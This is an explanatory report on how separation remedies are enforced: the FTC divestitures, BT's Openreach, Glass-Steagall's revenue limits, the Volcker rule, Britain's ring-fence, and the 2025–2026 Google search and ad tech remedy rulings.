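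Recent settlements combine divestitures with conduct duties. Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which the FTC required Ascension and AmSurg to sell seven surgical centers. The companies had to provide transition assistance for up to a year and could not poach the centers' employees, and a monitor checked that they complied. For ten years, Ascension also had to give notice before buying other surgical centers in the same areas.

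In another 2026 case, the self-service retail company 365 Retail had to sell Three Square Market, which needed 365 Retail's payment software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), an FTC commissioner explained that 365 Retail could undermine the sale by restricting access to the software at commercially reasonable prices. The settlement therefore added conduct rules to protect the buyer, but someone has to decide what price is reasonable for as long as the buyer relies on the software.

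### Openreach, a separate unit with the same owner

Britain tried to get some of the benefits of a breakup without changing who owned its telephone network. BT owned most of the lines to homes and offices, which competing telephone and broadband companies needed. In 2005 the communications regulator, Ofcom, accepted undertakings from BT instead of referring the industry for an investigation that could have led to a breakup. BT put the local network into a unit called Openreach, which had its own management and staff incentives. A board with a majority of independent members monitored whether BT treated competitors the same as its own businesses.

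The most useful rule required BT's own retail business to buy many of the same products as its competitors, at the same price and through the same ordering system. Delays in a shared system also hurt BT's retail customers, so a monitor has less need to compare thousands of individual repairs. It must still check that BT has not created a faster route for itself. The number of lines that competitors served with their own equipment in BT's exchanges rose from a few hundred thousand in 2005 to several million by 2010. Ofcom had also pushed down the price of these lines, so separation does not explain all of the growth.

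Even with a common queue, BT still set Openreach's budget and could choose investment projects that suited its retail business. In a review completed in 2016, Ofcom found that BT still had the incentive and ability to favor itself in this way. BT agreed in March 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own staff and a board with a majority of independent directors. BT kept full ownership, so the arrangement was still a functional separation despite the legal change.

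That same month, Ofcom fined BT £42 million over conduct from 2013 and 2014. Openreach had misused a contract term to reduce the compensation it paid to other companies when it installed high-speed business lines late. The 2005 separation had not prevented this, and equal treatment alone might not have either, because a monopoly can profit by underpaying every customer. The new reforms made favoritism more difficult and easier to detect, but BT still benefited from it and Ofcom still had to look for it. Ofcom created a unit to monitor the new arrangements.

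### Separation rules for whole industries

A statute can act before any violation to remove the kind of motive that remained at BT. In the early 1900s, a few railroads controlled most of Pennsylvania's anthracite coal and also carried coal for independent mines. A railroad could charge high freight rates, since whatever its own mines paid stayed within the company, or it could deny competitors wagons when demand was high. In 1906 Congress adopted the commodities clause, which barred railroads from carrying between states any goods they had produced or owned, except timber and any supplies for their own use.

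Supreme Court rulings made the clause harder to enforce by turning a question of ownership into one about conduct. At first, it seemed that an inspector would only have to ask who owned the coal. In 1909, however, the Court held that owning stock in a genuine coal company did not by itself give a railroad a forbidden interest in that company's coal. A railroad could also comply by selling its coal before transporting it. Railroads therefore moved mines into subsidiaries or sold coal to closely linked companies. The Court later struck down arrangements in which the coal company was merely a department of the railroad, so the government had to prove that the railroad actually controlled the coal company. Congress repealed the clause in 1995.

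Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, used this history in her 2019 law review article *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, which also examined rules for banks, telephone companies and television networks. In her account, lawmakers adopted these rules to prevent conflicts of interest and stop firms from using profits in a protected business to take over another. They also wanted to limit concentrated power and, in banking, to protect the wider financial system. A ban on owning a business is also easier to administer than a duty to treat its competitors fairly.

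Khan argues that officials dropped many of these rules because they adopted a narrower view of antitrust, in which vertical integration was usually efficient, not because the rules had failed. She proposes similar separations for dominant online platforms, which often compete with the businesses that depend on them.

Her history explains why a legislature might prefer separation, but it doesn't show that the benefits exceed the lost efficiencies. In *Structural Antitrust Relief Against Digital Platforms*, Hovenkamp (2024) argues that courts should consider injunctions first, then duties to make services work together, and breakups only as a last resort. He also argues that breaking up firms with large economies of scale has led to higher prices or business failures. His argument is strongest against dividing a network into competing parts, which may each be too small. It is weaker against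 separating a platform from a shop that sells on it, though the owner may lose savings from shared warehouses or data.

Some of the old rules also became less useful as markets changed. Trucks gave many shippers an alternative to the railroad, and cable television weakened the broadcast networks. Greene's mobile telephone ruling shows how leaving a ban in place too long can hurt customers. He considered the regional companies particularly well suited to compete in long distance, and the ban deprived customers of that competition wherever the original danger had passed. A legislature can avoid years of individual waivers by allowing no exceptions, but it then excludes useful competitors as well as harmful ones.

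### Which checks remain after a separation

A complete separation removes the need to monitor whether a firm favors the business it used to own. The sale and any services the buyer needs from the seller still require supervision, but for less time. Other checks continue for as long as the separation is meant to last.

| What someone must check | After a complete separation | What can undo the benefit |
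|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm favors its former business | No longer necessary | A repurchase, or entry into the same business again |
| Whether the buyer is independent and has the right assets | Necessary until it can compete without help | A weak buyer or a missing asset |
| Whether the seller provides promised supplies and services | Necessary during the transition | Dependence that outlasts the agreement |
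| Whether the firm stays out of the separated business | Necessary while the ban lasts | Expiry, waivers, repeal or a narrow court ruling |
| Whether a remaining monopoly overcharges or underserves everyone | Unchanged | The separation never addressed this problem |

The ban on returning to the separated business is usually the easiest of these to check. Buying back a telephone network is harder to hide than the reason for a late shipment, and American law requires notice of large mergers. The agency still has to be willing to object, and after 1996 the authorities allowed most of the old Bell System to recombine.

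## What does Glass-Steagall show about separation by law?

The Glass-Steagall Act, the best-known American separation law, lost much of its effect years before Congress repealed any of it. The agency that administered the act weakened it through its decisions, whereas court rulings had weakened the commodities clause that kept railroads out of the coal business. The name Glass-Steagall refers to four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, which Congress passed after thousands of banks had failed. They separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite securities and deal in them. Underwriters buy a company's new shares or bonds and resell them to investors, while dealers trade securities from their own inventory.

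### What the four sections barred

Section 16 barred national banks from underwriting or dealing in securities and from investing in company shares, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*. The banks could still buy and sell securities for customers, and government bonds were exempt. Section 21 barred securities firms from accepting deposits.

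These two sections stopped a single company from running both businesses, but one owner could still have held a company of each kind. Section 20 therefore prohibited Federal Reserve member banks from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing. Section 32 restricted shared officers, directors and employees.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking was never absolute, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian one, describes it as complete. The Act's wording supports Heritage, because section 20 did not bar banks from affiliating with a firm that underwrote securities only as a minor part of its business.

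### The conflict of interest

Suppose a bank has lent $20 million to a manufacturer that is running out of money. The bank's securities affiliate underwrites $20 million of the manufacturer's bonds and sells them to the public, and the manufacturer uses the proceeds to repay the bank. When the manufacturer fails, investors who trusted the bank's name bear the loss.

Congress wanted to remove this temptation. According to a paper by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, Congress also wanted to protect the stability of commercial banks and believed their securities business exaggerated swings in the economy.

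Economists later checked whether banks had sold bad securities to the public. In *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, Kroszner and Rajan (1994) compared securities that commercial and investment banks had underwritten before the Act. They found no evidence that commercial banks had fooled investors. Bank affiliates had underwritten higher-quality issues, which performed better than comparable issues underwritten by independent investment banks. Ang and Richardson studied bonds from 1926 to 1934 and also found lower default rates among those that bank affiliates had underwritten.

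Kroszner and Rajan attribute the result to investors' caution. Buyers appear to have known about the possible conflict and allowed for it, so an affiliate would have had trouble selling doubtful bonds at a good price. But the comparison concerns typical bond issues, so it does not rule out individual cases like the manufacturer's. It also does not test whether securities business made banks more likely to fail. On that question, the economist George Benston concluded that the evidence from before 1933 was "totally inconsistent" with the belief that it had.

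A second paper by Kroszner and Rajan, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), supports a milder form of separation. It found that banks got higher prices for the securities they underwrote if they kept underwriting organizationally separate from lending. Regulators' interest in firewalls between the two may therefore be reasonable, they write, although banks may build them without an order because investors pay more for the securities.

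### Turning two words into a number

By the 1980s, large banks wanted to return to underwriting. *Rethinking Glass-Steagall* (1984), a study from J.P. Morgan, argued that subsidiaries of bank holding companies (companies that own banks) should be free to underwrite corporate bonds and shares. Section 20 left room for some underwriting, since it prohibited an affiliate only if it was "engaged principally" in the business.

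The Federal Reserve Board, which supervises bank holding companies, decided in 1987 what "engaged principally" meant in section 20. One applicant, Bankers Trust, wanted "principal" to mean chief or largest, which would have let an affiliate earn up to half its income from underwriting and dealing. The Board chose a stricter reading, under which the activity could not be "substantial", and measured it by gross revenue. It judged that 5 to 10 percent of revenue would not be substantial and began with a limit of 5 percent to gain experience. In 1989 it raised the limit to 10 percent. *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) recounts these steps and raises the limit again, to 25 percent, although Congress had not changed the wording of section 20.

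The limit applied only to "ineligible" revenue, which came from securities that a bank could not underwrite or deal in itself. Revenue from government bonds and brokerage did not count against the limit, but it did increase the total revenue used to calculate it.

An affiliate with $1 billion of annual revenue could earn $50 million from ineligible securities under the first limit, $100 million under the second and $250 million under the third. If the limit is 10 percent and the affiliate is exactly at it, the share of its revenue that comes from ineligible securities can change even though it underwrites the same securities as before.

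| What changes | Ineligible revenue | Total revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $1,000 million | 10% |
| Interest earned on government bonds falls by $200 million | $100 million | $800 million | 12.5% |
| The group moves $500 million of government bond business into the affiliate | $100 million | $1,500 million | 6.7% |
| The Board reclassifies $30 million of bond interest as eligible | $70 million | $1,000 million | 7% |

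The affiliate breaks the law in the second row and gains room for more underwriting in the third and fourth. The Board faced similar changes in practice. In 1993 it found that unusual movements in interest rates had distorted the ratio, and offered an alternative test that corrected for them. Only five of the 41 authorized affiliates were using that test in 1996, because the systems it required were "expensive and complicated". The largest affiliates earned substantial eligible revenue from US government bonds. In 1996 the Board also declared the interest on most investment-grade debt eligible.

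The separation between commercial and investment banking had come to depend on a fraction that officials had to define, calculate and sometimes correct. They also had to enforce the limit on it, and in 1996 the Federal Reserve Board took action against Swiss Bank Corporation for exceeding that limit.

### Why 25 percent?

The Board gave several reasons for the last increase. Affiliates had begun to underwrite shares and risky corporate bonds, which bring in much larger fees than the short-term company debt and municipal bonds the Board had allowed in 1987. The same amount of underwriting therefore produced more ineligible revenue. Competition had also cut commissions on exchange-listed securities from 0.7–0.9 percent of a trade's value in the early 1980s to below 0.4 percent, which reduced eligible revenue.

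None of the opponents who wrote to the Board disputed this analysis. These changes justify some increase, but they do not by themselves show that the figure should be 25 percent. The Board relied mostly on its nine years of experience as a supervisor. It also noted that New York's banking department had chosen 25 percent when it interpreted the same phrase in a state law.

Securities firms, which would face new competition, objected that a quarter of a company's business is substantial in any ordinary sense. They also warned that the new limit could let banks join with the country's largest investment banks. The Board replied that it only had to ask whether its reading would have permitted the bank affiliates of the 1920s. It added that, judging from public accounts, these investment banks did not appear to meet the 25 percent limit.

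The Federal Reserve Board was also loosening the firewalls around these affiliates. *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control (Regulation Y)* (1997) modified the prudential conditions the Board had attached to its earlier approvals.

### Citicorp, Travelers and the repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp, one of the largest American banks, announced a merger with the insurance group Travelers. Travelers owned Salomon Smith Barney, one of the country's largest investment banks. The Board approved the merger that September on the condition that Salomon Smith Barney stay within the 25 percent limit. The securities firms' warning had come true in less than two years, while section 20 was still in force.

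Insurance was the greater legal obstacle. Another statute, the Bank Holding Company Act, barred a bank's owner from most insurance business but gave a new owner at least two years to comply. The merged company, Citigroup, would have had to sell much of its insurance business if Congress had not changed the law.

In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32 and let one holding company own banks, securities firms and insurers. Sections 16 and 21 remained, so a bank still could not underwrite corporate shares itself and a securities firm could not take deposits. But the two could now belong to the same group without any limit on revenue. By then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Permissible Securities Activities of Commercial Banks Under the Glass-Steagall Act* points out, two decades of rulings by agencies and courts had greatly widened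 banks' role in securities.

### Did the repeal contribute to the 2008 crisis?

Citigroup is the best example for those who blame the repeal. It lost heavily on packages of mortgage-linked securities that its investment bank had assembled, and its deposit-taking bank had promised to buy some of them back. The government gave it $45 billion in capital and guaranteed part of its losses on about $300 billion of assets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has also argued that the repeal led the risk-taking culture of investment banking to dominate the merged firms.

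Defenders of the repeal point out that most of the firms that failed or nearly failed had not made use of it.

| Firm | Its trouble in 2008 | Would the old Act have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers | Short-term lenders withdrew from these investment banks | No, because neither belonged to a large commercial banking group |
| Washington Mutual, IndyMac | Losses on home loans | No, because mortgage lending was ordinary banking |
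| AIG | Payments due on insurance-like contracts covering mortgage securities | No, because it was mainly an insurer |
| Citigroup | Losses on mortgage securities that it had packaged and kept | Partly: a strict section 20 would have kept Salomon Smith Barney out of the group |

The Act would also have obstructed two of the rescues, JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns and Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch. On a strict reading of section 20, neither bank could have owned an investment bank of that kind.

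Even in Citigroup's case, the repeal explains little, because the Board had approved the merger under the old law. Banks could also buy highly rated mortgage securities for themselves while all four sections were in force. The argument is stronger if it covers the whole period since 1987, not just the 1999 vote. Citigroup would probably have been smaller and simpler if the limit had stayed at 5 percent.

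Section 21 barred investment banks from accepting deposits, but the law did not treat their overnight borrowing as deposits. They borrowed heavily this way, often from money market funds, whose investors expected to withdraw their cash at any time. This funding could disappear as quickly as deposits in a bank run. A restored Act with the old definitions would still not cover such borrowing.

Both parties nevertheless wanted to restore the Act in some form in 2016, although Congress had already chosen a different kind of limit. Cato records that the Republican platform called for reinstating the Act and the Democratic platform for an "updated and modernized version".

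### The Volcker rule and the purpose of a trade

The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, generally bars banks and their affiliates from proprietary trading (speculating on their own account) and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds. They may still underwrite securities, hedge their risks and make markets (standing ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade). A single group can therefore own both a bank and a large trading business, but the rule prohibits some kinds of trading.

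Suppose a bank buys $50 million of corporate bonds on Monday. The same purchase, from the same seller at the same price, is lawful market-making if the bank expects customers to want the bonds that week, but proprietary trading if it expects the price to rise and wants the profit.

Regulators have to infer a trade's purpose from the bank's records. A market maker usually sells quickly and profits from the difference between its buying and selling prices. A speculator may hold the bonds for months and profit mostly from a rise in their price. But a market maker can hold bonds for months too if no customer wants them. The original regulations, which five agencies issued in 2013, therefore required large trading banks to report measures such as how fast each desk's inventory turned over. They also presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show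 otherwise.

In 2018 the agencies proposed replacing the test of intent with a simpler one based on how a bank accounted for a position. *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch* reported bankers' objections that the new definition could cover the safe assets that banks hold in case depositors withdraw money. The proposal also required banks to notify regulators promptly whenever they exceeded certain limits, and experts quoted in *Volcker rule revisions may complicate compliance, experts warn* thought this could complicate compliance.

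The agencies dropped the accounting test in 2019. They also reversed the 60-day presumption, so that positions held for 60 days or more are now presumed not to be proprietary. They reserved the heaviest duties for banks with more than $20 billion of trading assets, a threshold described in GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*. Banks with less than $1 billion of trading assets are presumed to comply. Congress had already exempted most banks with total assets of $10 billion or less in 2018.

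In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out to renew its reporting and record-keeping requirements unchanged. According to PolicyRisk, the OCC estimated that they took 39 institutions 20,410 hours a year, or about 520 hours each, which is roughly a quarter of one employee's working year. The estimate covers paperwork and leaves out most of the cost of running a trading desk so that its records will satisfy an examiner.

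Examiners must also have time to study the records. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told their examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). This did not amend the Volcker rule, but examiners might now be less likely to investigate a desk that breaks the rule and makes money, because it may not look like a material risk.

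### Venture capital funds

A ban on owning funds seems easier to check than a ban on a kind of trade, because an examiner can look for the bank's name among a fund's investors. But regulators still had to decide which funds the Volcker rule's ban covered, and in 2020 they excluded venture capital funds, which invest in young companies.

The next year, the OCC warned that other laws still prohibited most such investments. In a bulletin reposted as *Investments*, it said that excluding a fund from the Volcker rule did not make the fund a permissible investment for a bank. Federal Financial Analytics (2021), a consulting firm, said the bulletin in many respects undid one part of the 2020 change.

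On December 2, 2026, the OCC withdrew that bulletin. National banks may now take non-controlling stakes in venture capital funds, including funds that invest in financial technology, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Confirms National Banks May Make Non-Controlling Venture Capital Fund Investments* (2026). The Volcker rule still applies, and each investment must be "convenient and useful" to the bank's business, not a passive investment unrelated to it. Examiners could once object to most stakes in venture funds, but now they have to judge why the bank wants each one.

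### The British ring-fence

Britain's ring-fence, created by a 2013 law and fully in effect since 2019, requires the largest banking groups to keep the deposits of households and small businesses in a bank separate from their investment banking. The same parent may own both, as in the functional separation of BT's network, though the ring-fenced bank also has its own capital and cannot do most kinds of trading.

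In most cases an inspector can check which company holds a deposit or a trading position without asking about anyone's purpose. Dealings between the companies are harder to supervise. Suppose a ring-fenced bank lends £5 billion to its sister investment bank at 4 percent when an outside lender would charge 5 percent. The investment bank then receives a subsidy of £50 million a year from a bank meant to protect ordinary depositors. The rules therefore require dealings within the group to be on market terms and limit how much the ring-fenced bank may lend to its sister companies. Someone has to determine those terms, as with the pipeline's tariffs.

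The ring-fenced bank must also be able to keep operating if the rest of the group collapses. If its payment system belonged to a sister company that became insolvent, depositors might be unable to reach their money even though their bank was sound. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote rules on shared services for this reason.

The ring-fence originally applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, broadly those of individuals and small businesses. HM Treasury announced its decisions on a first round of changes in *A smarter ring-fencing regime* in November 2024, and the threshold rose to £35 billion in February 2025. A group above the threshold is covered if it also does material investment banking, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA announces ring-fence change to reduce costs*. FStech's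 *UK Treasury waters down post-2008 ringfencing regulations* lists five groups currently subject to the rules: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

### The changes of 2026

HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, a broader review completed in May 2026, concluded that the ring-fence still supports financial stability but should become more flexible. Some banks had wanted the government to abolish it, according to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*.

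The main proposal is a Growth Allowance, which would let a ring-fenced bank use a limited part of its balance sheet for activities the rules otherwise prohibit. HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* estimates that the allowance and a wider range of permitted products could provide up to £80 billion in additional support for businesses.

An allowance of this kind introduces a ratio, much as section 20 did. Suppose the limit were 5 percent of assets. A ring-fenced bank with assets of £300 billion could hold up to £15 billion of otherwise prohibited business. If its assets shrank to £250 billion, the limit would fall to £12.5 billion. A bank that had used its full allowance would then have to sell some of that business or break the rule, even though it had added none. Officials would have to choose the measure, decide what counts towards the limit,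 and deal with requests to raise it. The British allowance would at least be explicit in law, whereas the Federal Reserve had to set its percentage by interpreting the word "principally" in section 20.

The PRA also planned to relax its rules on how groups share computer systems and back-office work. In May it proposed more flexibility. By July it was proposing to remove the rules, according to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026). The PRA argues that this is safe because Britain now has a full resolution regime, under which the authorities take over a failing bank and keep its essential services running.

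That argument is reasonable, but accepting it would replace one kind of supervision with another. An inspector can check compliance with a rule about who owns the computers by looking at a contract or a register of assets. A resolution plan depends on officials' judgment that the bank could keep paying its customers during a crisis, and nobody can fully test that judgment in advance. According to HM Treasury's *Aligning the ring-fencing and resolution regimes*, an independent panel had gone further in 2022, recommending a power to release banks from the ring-fence entirely once the authorities judge them resolvable.

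### Who could move the lines?

The easiest rule to enforce was a flat ban on an activity within a particular company, such as section 16's ban on underwriting corporate shares, because an examiner needed only one forbidden transaction to prove a breach. Supervision took more work when the law allowed some of the activity, and still more when legality depended on the activity's purpose.

| Line | What an examiner must establish | Who has moved it |
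|---|---|---|
| Section 20, from 1987 | Ineligible revenue as a share of the total | The Federal Reserve, then Congress by repeal |
| Volcker rule on trading | Whether a position serves customers or is a bet | Five agencies, and Congress for smaller banks |
| UK ring-fence | Which company holds the business, and on what terms the companies deal with each other | Parliament and the Treasury, with more power passing to the PRA |

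The Federal Reserve rejected as unworkable a more accurate test based on the character of each security, and it thought that case-by-case decisions would lead to inconsistency among examiners. A single percentage was easier to apply, but banks could ask the Board to raise it, and several asked for 49 percent instead of 25.

Still, the statute's wording restricted how far the Board could move the limit. The Board acknowledged that it could not raise the limit to 100 percent, even if it found that securities affiliates posed almost no risk, because Congress had decided that a bank could not have an affiliate engaged principally in the securities business. Only Congress could remove the limit altogether. The Board also could not use section 20 to lower the limit to zero if the risks turned out to be extreme.

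A separation statute gives a whole industry a reason to seek changes, not just one firm as with a breakup order. The banks spent more than a decade asking for a looser reading of section 20, and each concession made the remaining limit harder to justify. In 1996 the Securities Industry Association, the securities firms' trade group, feared that banks would stop supporting new legislation once the Board had given them most of what they wanted. Congress still passed such legislation in 1999, when Citigroup had even more to gain from a change in the law.

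Britain is making its ring-fencing rules easier to change. The Treasury wants to put more of the detail in PRA rules instead of what it calls "rigid legislation", so that the regulator can adapt it as banking changes. The PRA could then close a loophole without waiting for Parliament. It could also relax a requirement, and since 2023 it has had a secondary duty to support growth and competitiveness alongside its main duty to keep banks safe. The government plans its first review of the £35 billion threshold for 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT policy paper Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026).

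## How do courts choose, and who checks compliance?

A judge in a monopolization case has to justify a breakup by what one company did, whereas Congress wrote Glass-Steagall for a whole industry. The leading American test comes from *United States v. Microsoft*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside the order to break up Microsoft in 2001. Two judges have since applied the test to Google, in September 2025 and September 2026, and both refused to order a sale.

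### How much of the monopoly came from the violation?

The appeals court required only that Microsoft's conduct be reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly to hold it liable. Nobody could determine how Netscape or Java would have developed without Microsoft's interference, and the judges thought this uncertainty should count against Microsoft because it had caused it.

Courts require clearer evidence of a "significant causal connection" between a company's unlawful acts and its monopoly before they order a breakup. A structural remedy aims to eliminate the monopoly itself, which the company may have gained partly by lawful means. Without that evidence, a court should normally forbid the acts and leave the company intact.

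Suppose the pipeline company signed every refiner to an exclusive contract, and investors then abandoned their plans for a second pipeline. The contracts could easily have deterred the investors, which is enough for liability. To split the company, the government would also have to show that the second pipeline would probably have been built and taken a good share of the business. If the investors had already failed to get a permit, the court would cancel the contracts but would have little reason to break up the company.

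The test is hard for plaintiffs to meet because a monopolist that stops a competitor early also destroys the evidence of what that competitor might have become. It is also hard to reconcile with du Pont, where the Supreme Court said that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favor. In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta quoted both rulings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of December 5. He rejected remedies that lacked a factual basis and deferred to the plaintiffs only where doubts remained after weighing the evidence.

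### Chrome and the search monopoly

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the exclusive default search engine. The payments totaled tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). The contracts kept competitors from getting enough queries to improve their results.

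The plaintiffs asked Mehta to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, and to sell the Android operating system later if the other remedies failed. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2, 2025) that they had "overreached", because Google had not used either asset to impose the illegal restraints. According to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, he also found no significant causal connection between Chrome and the search monopoly, and no proof that behavioral remedies would be inadequate without a sale.

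Google proposed only a three-year ban on exclusive contracts. Mehta considered a ban insufficient on its own. The judgment he entered in December 2025 runs for six years and also requires Google to help its competitors. Google must share some of its search index and user-interaction data with them, so that it doesn't keep the benefit of scale that the illegal contracts brought. It must also syndicate search results and text ads, which competitors can show on their own sites while they develop their own technology. Google may still pay for default placement, but it cannot make any payment conditional on keeping its products in place for more than a year.

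Generative AI chatbots had become a possible threat to Google since the liability trial, which made Mehta more cautious about predicting the market. But he also worried that Google would carry its dominance into these products, so he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app.

The parties then disagreed about how to define a "GenAI Product". The plaintiffs' definition covered anything that used generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrow categories that might have missed its future products. Mehta settled on products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. Someone will have to apply this definition to each new product for as long as the judgment lasts.

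Both sides have appealed. Google challenges the finding of liability and the duties to share data and syndicate results. It argues that it earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*).

The government's cross-appeal challenges Mehta's decision not to ban the payments, which he made because losing the money could cripple some of the companies that receive it. In its brief of October 21, 2026, the Department of Justice argues that he put such concerns ahead of effective relief and failed to follow du Pont, under which hardship does not justify an ineffective remedy. The cross-appeal does not cover Chrome, so Google will probably keep the browser whatever the appeals court decides. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief.

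### AdX and the advertising monopolies

The second Google case concerns the software that fills advertising space on websites. When a reader opens a news site, the publisher's ad server chooses which ad to show. It can request bids from an ad exchange, which collects them from advertisers' buying tools. Google owns the dominant ad server, DFP, and the dominant exchange, AdX. It also owns Google Ads (formerly AdWords), a buying tool used by many of the advertisers Google attracts through search.

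In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained monopolies in ad servers and ad exchanges. Google had tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, so a publisher that wanted real-time bids from AdX had to use DFP. It had also set auction rules that favored AdX. First Look let AdX buy space before other exchanges could bid. Last Look let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own. Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

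The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice of ad, and sell the rest of DFP later if competition did not recover. Brinkema refused all three requests in a short order on September 2, 2026, and the court unsealed her 106-page opinion two weeks later.

Brinkema found that the plaintiffs had not met the Microsoft test, according to the National Law Review, which supports the outcome. Google's position was due in substantial part to lawful factors, including the advertisers that search brought to AdWords, years of investment and acquisitions that regulators had cleared. Brinkema acknowledged that the question was "arguably closer" than in the search case, where Mehta had found only that Google unlawfully maintained its monopolies. The Department of Justice had relied on this difference in its brief before the remedies trial.

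Her other reasons were practical. The systems that AdX depends on contain more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations have taken five to eight years, while Google could carry out the behavioral remedies within 15 months. Publishing DFP's auction code would also have been complicated, since one function relies on a daily computation that runs on 4,000 machines for ten hours. The plaintiffs had also never argued that the auction code was part of the violation.

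Brinkema also counted the lack of a buyer for AdX against the plaintiffs. In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) objects that interested companies did testify, but said they could not commit to a purchase before examining the business, as any acquirer would. Montoya works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but her objection is reasonable, since a court can order a sale first and approve the buyer later. Still, the failures of Haggen and Dish show why a judge might want to know beforehand who the buyer would be.

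### Evidence that Google replaced its old tactics

The plaintiffs argued more broadly that nobody could trust Google to run the exchange. They presented evidence that whenever Google phased out a policy customers found coercive, it replaced it with another that also favored its own business. In 2019, for example, it gave up Last Look and introduced the Unified Pricing Rules. According to Montoya, the plaintiffs also showed that Google had violated remedies that foreign competition authorities had ordered for the same practices. Government lawyers warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* reports.

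Brinkema concluded that the demand for a sale was based on distrust of Google and "an unrealistic desire for certainty." Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and she thought that contempt penalties and a growing number of private lawsuits would restrain Google.

Montoya thinks the judge played this evidence down. When Google replaced one policy with another, it was usually responding to customers, and no American court had yet ordered it to stop, so those changes may not rebut the presumption that it will obey a court. Violations of foreign remedies are harder to dismiss, because in those cases Google had already received orders about the same conduct.

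The order tries to prevent substitution by banning several practices at once. Google may not tie DFP to AdX or recreate the tie by other means, and it may not use any of the three auction rules. AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as it gives DFP. Google must also connect DFP and AdX to Prebid, free open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from many exchanges. The plaintiffs' own expert estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, close to what its competitors charge.

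Both judges nevertheless refused to add general clauses against circumvention and retaliation. They found the proposed clauses too vague under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), which requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. The refusal protects Google from punishment for conduct it could not have known was forbidden. It also means that if Google invents a tactic none of the specific bans covers, the plaintiffs will have to ask for a new order instead of a penalty.

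| | Search case | Ad tech case |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that the judge refused | Chrome, and possibly Android later | AdX, and possibly the rest of DFP later |
| Term the plaintiffs sought | Up to 10 years | 15 years |
| Term Google sought | 3 years | 6 years |
| Term the judge chose | 6 years | 6 years |
| Supervision | Technical committee | Monitor, technical committee and internal compliance officer |
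| Status in mid-November 2026 | Judgment entered, both sides appealing | Judgment not yet entered, Google planning to appeal |

On October 2, 2026, Google and the DOJ filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment with their competing wording in brackets. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* found no major disagreement about the core remedies but many disagreements about timing and oversight. The DOJ wanted Google to connect AdX to Prebid within six months, and Google wanted twelve. The DOJ would let publishers export their data while considering another ad server, but Google would require them to decide to switch first.

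The Justice Department and Google also disagreed about how soon the remedies should reach publishers outside the United States. Brinkema had rejected Google's request to limit the remedies to the United States, but under Google's wording, publishers elsewhere could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law required it (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). In November the parties were still working through the judgment, according to Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over*.

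### No direct channel from AdWords to DFP

One provision of the ad tech order limits how Google can build its products. AdWords may no longer bid directly into DFP and must send its bids through AdX or Prebid, as other buyers do. The remedy is behavioral because Google keeps AdWords, DFP and AdX, but it removes a route that Google could have used to favor itself.

The ban on AdWords bidding directly into DFP makes part of the monitor's job easier. The monitor only has to establish whether a direct channel exists, rather than compare AdWords' bids into DFP with its bids elsewhere and decide whether any differences are justified. One such channel proves a breach, much as one forbidden transaction did under section 16 of Glass-Steagall.

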